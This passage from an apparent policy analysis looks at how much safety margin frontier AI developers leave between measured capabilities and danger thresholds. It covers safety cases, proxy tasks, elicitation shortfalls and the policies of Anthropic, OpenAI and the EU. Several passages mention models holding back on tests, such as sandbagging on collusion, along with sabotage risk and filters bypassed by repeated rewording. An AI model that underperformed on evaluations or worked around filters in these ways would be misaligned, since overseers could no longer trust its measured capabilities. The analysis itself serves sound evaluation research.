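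The published calibration errors measure how far off the predictions were but not in which direction, so an error of 0.037 could come from predictions that were mostly too low, mostly too high or evenly split.

*Bridging Foundational and Agentic Capabilities of LLMs* (2026) uses models' scores on basic abilities to predict how well they carry out tasks as agents, and reports whether they did better or worse than predicted. The tasks fall into seven categories, including recovering from errors. The predictions for each family of models relied on results from the other families, and they beat a simple average in all seven categories. The Claude services tended to do better than predicted and Gemini 3.1 Pro did worse, while the rest had mixed results.

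An evaluator who applied this method to a new Claude model would therefore probably predict too low a score, but raising the prediction to correct for this would make it less accurate for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The result also can't show that basic scores underrate agents in general. The predictions are based on how other models performed, so some models will almost always score above their predictions and others below.

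The size of the untested part is a firmer guide. Suppose 95% of a new setting's tasks resemble tested ones and nobody knows anything about the other 5%. If a model succeeds on 80% of the familiar tasks, its overall success rate must lie between 76% and 81%, so an estimate of 80% could be 4 points too high but only 1 point too low. If it succeeds on 5% of the familiar tasks, its overall rate must lie between about 5% and 10%, so an estimate of 5% could be almost 5 points too low but barely too high. When a model scores low on dangerous tasks, an estimate of its success rate on them in a new setting therefore has much more room to be too low than too high.

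Evaluators could use data they already have to check whether predictions tend to be too high or too low. For each held-back benchmark, they would record whether the actual success rate was above or below the predicted one. If the benchmarks were independent, an unbiased predictor would have about a 5% chance of underestimating the success rate on at least eight of ten. Separating the results for models with and without tools would also show whether the errors came from the predictor or the original elicitation.

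## How much margin should be left for what tests miss?

A company can allow for estimates that are too low by leaving a safety margin between a system's measured score and the level at which precautions become necessary. To decide how wide the margin should be, the company has to know where its case for safety could fail. For dangerous capabilities, that case is usually an inability argument, the claim that a system is safe because tests show it can't do the harmful thing.

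Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, set out such an argument for cyberattacks. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable. The nuclear, aviation and railway industries already use them. Reduced to its essentials, an inability argument has four premises:

1. The evaluators have specified every threat that matters.
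2. A system that could carry out the threat would also be able to do the proxy task.
3. The testers got close to the system's best performance on the proxy task, and it still fell short.
4. The result will hold until the next test.

If the four premises are independent and each has a 90% chance of being true, there is only a 66% chance that all four are true. Four fairly convincing premises can therefore add up to an unconvincing case. The chance of harm is not necessarily 34%, because a system can be harmless even when the argument for its safety fails. Goemans and colleagues treat each claim in their template as simply true or false, and suggest that attaching probabilities might be more accurate.

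### Threats that nobody listed

The template describes a threat by its attacker, method and target. In one example, a person without technical expertise uses a model to find and exploit flaws in critical national infrastructure. The developer has to show that the model can't raise this person's ability to that of a cybersecurity apprentice, the next level of attacker. Goemans and colleagues advise developers to test at least the easiest threats, because a model that can't help with basic attacks is unlikely to help with advanced ones. This reasoning is weaker for models than for people, since a model can fail at an easy task and still succeed at a hard one. Evaluators should therefore test some difficult threats too.

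Tests can't cover kinds of attack that nobody has thought of, so the template relies on monitoring to catch them. The developer has to show that it would notice a new kind of attack, revise the safety case and take the system offline quickly if necessary. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that harm could occur before the developer responds, and that a company has strong reasons not to withdraw a product. A developer that has published the model can't withdraw it at all. For new kinds of attack, the safety case therefore depends on the developer responding in time rather than on the system being unable to cause harm.

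In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) think evaluators might be able to justify the first premise for misuse by people, if they can find every route an attacker could find. They consider it much harder to justify for a system acting on its own, which may notice routes that people miss. They want regulators to make developers publish and defend such assumptions, with outside experts reviewing the defence. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) partly follows this proposal. Its case about misaligned models includes the explicit claim "Threat modeling is sufficient", which critics can dispute directly.

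### Proxy tasks that a system can bypass

The second premise depends on logic as well as testing. Failing the proxy task shows that a system can't do the dangerous task only if every system that can do the dangerous task can also do the proxy. Barnett and Thiergart therefore require the proxy to be a necessary step, and point out that an unforeseen route to the same goal would defeat the argument. For example, if testers measure whether an agent can exploit flaws in a company's software, a low score doesn't rule out that the agent could persuade an employee to hand over a password.

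Goemans and colleagues define a proxy more loosely, as a practical test on which performance is correlated with the dangerous capability. Such a test can provide useful evidence, but the strength of that evidence depends on how many capable systems would fail it. Suppose 200 of 1,000 models can do the dangerous task. If 90% of the capable models pass the proxy and 90% of the others fail it, 740 models fail, and 20 of those (2.7%) can do the task. If a shortcut means only 60% of the capable models pass, 800 models fail, and 80 of those (10%) can do the task. Evaluators who didn't know about the shortcut would still believe the figure was 2.7%.

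Evaluators can support a proxy by asking experts, by testing how people of different skill levels do on it, or by checking whether it can be used to predict results in new settings. Goemans and colleagues also warn that commercial pressure could lead evaluators to choose tasks that the system does badly on. The obvious protection is to have outsiders review the tasks.

Splitting a dangerous job into parts and testing each one can also make a system look safer than it is. Barnett and Thiergart describe a system that narrowly fails the test for every part, and so appears safe, but could still reach the required level by learning from material in its prompt. A tester who records only passes and fails would treat this system like one that came nowhere near passing.

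### Whom the testers have to outperform

Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* divides the third premise into two questions. The first is whether the testers elicited as much capability from the system as a human attacker could. The second is whether, even without an attacker, the system might do something dangerous in real use that it didn't do in the test.

The margin needed depends partly on how testers compare with attackers in skill and labour. A team of 100 full-time contractors probably outnumbers all the terrorists who would work alone with a given model, and its members are probably more skilled. Testers can gain a further advantage by using a version of the model without safety training, or by training it for the dangerous task. They lose this advantage if the developer publishes the model or someone steals it. Even if neither happens, a hostile state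 may have resources that testers lack, such as a private collection of software flaws to use as training examples. To allow for this, Goemans and colleagues recommend "sufficiently conservative" thresholds, but they don't explain how to calculate them.

The second question is harder because testers have no human attacker to compare the model with. They can train the model on some dangerous tasks and measure it on others, which should remove a general habit of holding back. But an example from Redwood Research splits ten tasks evenly between training and testing. If the model holds back only on colluding with other models, and that task is in the test set, the training may never correct it. Training on human demonstrations can also fail because the model's best method may not be a human one. On the machine-learning tasks in RE-Bench, AI agents checked their score about eight times as often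 as human experts did, so teaching them to work like the experts might have made them worse.

Redwood Research accepts that elicitation will often be imperfect and says this is fine if the safety margin is large enough to cover the shortfall. The size of the margin is therefore an empirical question, which testers can partly answer from past shortfalls.

### How long a result lasts

A test measures a system with particular tools at a particular time. Redwood Research recommends treating a changing deployment as a series of fixed ones and repeating the test as harnesses and training methods improve. This works only while the developer controls the software, because only then can the developer respond to a bad result. Before publishing a model, the developer would have to anticipate everything outside researchers might later discover.

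For successors still in training, developers have tried to leave a buffer between a warning sign and the danger. They usually measure it in effective compute, which is training computation adjusted for better algorithms. Suppose the danger begins at six times the effective compute at which the warning appears, and the developer repeats its tests after every fourfold increase. A model just below the warning level at one test will be just below four times that level at the next, which leaves the developer some time to act. But if the danger begins at three times the warning level, the model can pass both the warning and the danger points between tests. Barnett and Thiergart observe that nobody can reliably predict the size of this gap, or even whether it exists.

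### A worked example with an eight-hour threshold

A hypothetical policy requires a company to add safeguards once its agents can succeed 80% of the time on security tasks that take a skilled person 8 hours. Testers cap each attempt at 2.5 million tokens and measure a time horizon of 2 hours. The system passes, apparently with a fourfold margin.

With the AI Security Institute's larger cap of 50 million tokens, however, the estimated horizon would be about 14 hours, 6 hours over the threshold. That estimate is uncertain, but the larger budget would only have to quadruple the horizon to reverse the conclusion.

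The company could test with the larger budget, or keep the small budget and divide the threshold by seven, which lowers it to about 1 hour and 9 minutes. Testing with the larger budget is better if the company has the resources, because the sevenfold gap came from other models on other tasks and may not apply here.

The gap may also widen, because the horizon has been growing faster at the larger budget. If the horizon kept doubling every 4.7 months at the small budget and every 2.9 months at the large one, the two horizons would be about 5 and 59 hours after six months. Their ratio would have risen from 7 to 12, and a sevenfold margin would no longer be enough.

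The success rate in the threshold matters too. An 80% rate suits a company that wants dependable work, but an attacker who can keep trying needs only a much lower one.

These corrections adjust the estimate of what the system can do, but a new route can make the task itself easier. Suppose evaluators believe that stealing a particular database would take a skilled person 40 hours. They measure a horizon of 2 hours, multiply it by seven and conclude that the database is safe, since 14 hours is far below 40. But the company has left an unprotected backup online, and a skilled person who thought of looking for it could copy the data in 90 minutes, which is already within the agent's measured horizon. To prevent the mistake with a margin alone, the evaluators would have had to multiply the horizon by 20, and they had no reason to choose that number before somebody found the backup.

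A margin based on past gaps covers the kinds of shortfall testers have already measured, such as small budgets and missing tools, but it offers no particular protection against unforeseen routes. To guard against those, a company needs outsiders looking for new routes, or safeguards that work whichever route a system takes.

### What current rules require

The 2023 version of Anthropic's testing method included a sixfold buffer and the use of 1% of compute for elicitation, according to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). Anthropic dropped both numbers in October 2024, explaining that specific methods can become outdated and that the science of evaluation was not mature enough to predict precisely how large a buffer should be.

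The company had also struggled to follow its own rule. Anthropic (2026) acknowledges that the tests in one area weren't designed to establish the sixfold buffer. Some tests also lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model reason in writing or choosing the best of several answers. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk, but they show that a precise number gives little protection if nobody can measure whether a model meets it.

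The replacement rule, in the May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, relied on judgement. The company could release a model with its existing safeguards if the model's capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. The version in force from July 2026 has neither a numerical margin nor a general rule about elicitation. Instead, Anthropic commits to putting "significant effort" into investigating the case for risk and to publishing a risk report every three to six months.

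The July 2026 policy uses numbers to define when a capability becomes dangerous, but not to set how much margin to leave before that point. For example, Anthropic considers the threshold for AI that automates AI research met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if it observes or expects a doubling in the speed of AI progress for reasons that plausibly include automation.

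The word "expects" can give the company a margin of time, because it can act before any model meets the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic did this in November 2026, when it declared in a financial filing that it had met the threshold, citing "what we expect from future models" rather than observations of current ones. A day earlier, it had published its assessment that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold, though it called this uncertain.

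METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Both can be true because an early warning threshold is meant to be crossed before the risk becomes high.

OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework has two levels, "High" for models that could amplify existing routes to severe harm and "Critical" for models that could create new ones. OpenAI requires safeguards before releasing a High model and while developing a Critical one. Its tests are meant to approximate the most an expected attacker could get out of a model, so they use the best available harness and a version of the model that rarely refuses.

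The framework sets no numerical margin, but in practice OpenAI has left some margin by classifying models early. In July 2025 it treated ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that could use a computer, as High for biological and chemical risks. It did so without definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe harm. This protects against tests that understate a model's abilities, but outsiders can't tell in advance how much doubt OpenAI will consider enough to classify a model as High.

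The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is the most explicit about margins. It is voluntary, and companies can use it to show they comply with the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign its safety chapter must leave a margin. They choose its size, but it must suit the risk and account for weak elicitation, the past accuracy of similar assessments, later gains in capability and the possibility that people will get around safeguards. Their elicitation must also be at least state of the art and match what people misusing the model could realistically achieve.

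| Rule | Elicitation | Margin | Number for the margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | 1% of compute | Buffer in effective compute | Sixfold |
| Anthropic, May 2025 | Match the expected efforts of attackers | "Sufficiently far away" from the threshold | None |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | No general rule | No general rule | None |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Approximate the most an expected attacker could extract | None stated; early classification in practice | None |
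| EU code, July 2025 | At least state of the art | Must suit the risk and account for listed uncertainties | None |

Omitting the numbers is defensible, since a single multiplier wouldn't suit every test, but companies could still be much more specific. For each test, they could publish the gap they assumed, the earlier results behind that assumption and the score that would have changed their decision. Outsiders could then compare the assumed gap with the gap later found with better elicitation.

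### The case against wide margins

A wide margin has drawbacks even when nothing goes wrong. In the eight-hour example, dividing the threshold by seven brings the safeguards forward by 2.8 doublings of the horizon, or about 13 months if it doubles every 4.7 months. If the original test had captured nearly everything the system could do, users would lose access to whatever the safeguards block for more than a year. If the model helps defenders repair software, some of that lost access would also reduce safety.

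False alarms can also make a threshold less useful. Suppose two of a company's next 20 models will be dangerous, and a wide margin flags both along with nine harmless ones. Staff who have seen nine false alarms may treat the next flag as a formality.

One threshold in Anthropic's policy came to look too strict. The company originally planned stronger safeguards for models that could copy themselves and operate independently. In 2024 it decided that the level of ability it had first considered didn't require those safeguards, and it turned the threshold into a checkpoint that prompts further tests. A margin below the original threshold would have triggered costly safeguards even earlier. But a sceptic could say that the company relaxed the rule before it became expensive, and an outsider can't easily tell which explanation is right.

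Another argument, from Anthropic, is that if one developer pauses to add safety measures while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace. This concern is serious, but it applies less to precautions that cause little delay, and Anthropic benefits from continuing.

At the other extreme, Barnett and Thiergart propose stopping development of high-risk systems unless the assumptions behind the tests hold with very high probability. Since they think nobody can currently justify many of those assumptions, their rule would stop much frontier work. They would accept this because they are concerned with irreversible catastrophes. Someone who thinks such catastrophes are unlikely, or that delay is very harmful, will want a weaker rule.

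Much of this disagreement is about how sure a company must be before it acts, which should depend on the precaution. If a precaution costs c and would prevent a harm of size h, it is worth taking when the probability of that harm exceeds c/h. Suppose the harm is 1,000 units, monitoring costs 1 unit and cancelling a release costs 100. Monitoring is worthwhile if the probability of harm is above 0.1%, and cancelling the release only if it is above 10%. A company should therefore use a wide margin for cheap precautions and a narrower one for expensive ones, instead of a single margin for all of them.

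### Reducing the margin needed

Staged release lets a company learn from real use before everyone has access. If a model takes a harmful action in one ordinary task in 10,000, a limited release covering 100,000 tasks would produce about ten cases. The company still has to notice them, and the approach fails if a single case would be catastrophic. It also doesn't address risks from using the model inside the company before release.

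Repeat testing reduces the part of the margin that covers later improvements, because each result doesn't have to last as long. But in 2024 Anthropic lengthened the interval between its tests from three months to six, because the shorter interval had forced its teams to prioritise frequent tests over thorough ones. A company could keep a long interval for full evaluations and run a short test whenever someone finds a better harness or the model gets a new tool.

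The third option is to add safeguards that don't depend on the system being unable to cause harm. Goemans and colleagues describe two kinds of safety argument besides inability. A control argument is that the safeguards around the system prevent the harm, and a trustworthiness argument is that the system could cause the harm but reliably won't. Anthropic moved in this direction in February 2026. It judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for AI research but admitted that "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult". Rather than rely on that judgement alone, it published a report on the risk that the model would sabotage its work and on the measures against this.

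Testers can overestimate how well safeguards work, so safeguards need margins of their own. If a filter blocks 99% of harmful requests, someone who tries 100 independent rewordings still has a 63% chance of getting at least one through. A second filter that stops 90% of what the first one misses would lower that chance to about 10%, if the two fail independently. If the same trick fools both, the second filter adds very little, so testers should look for attacks that defeat both.
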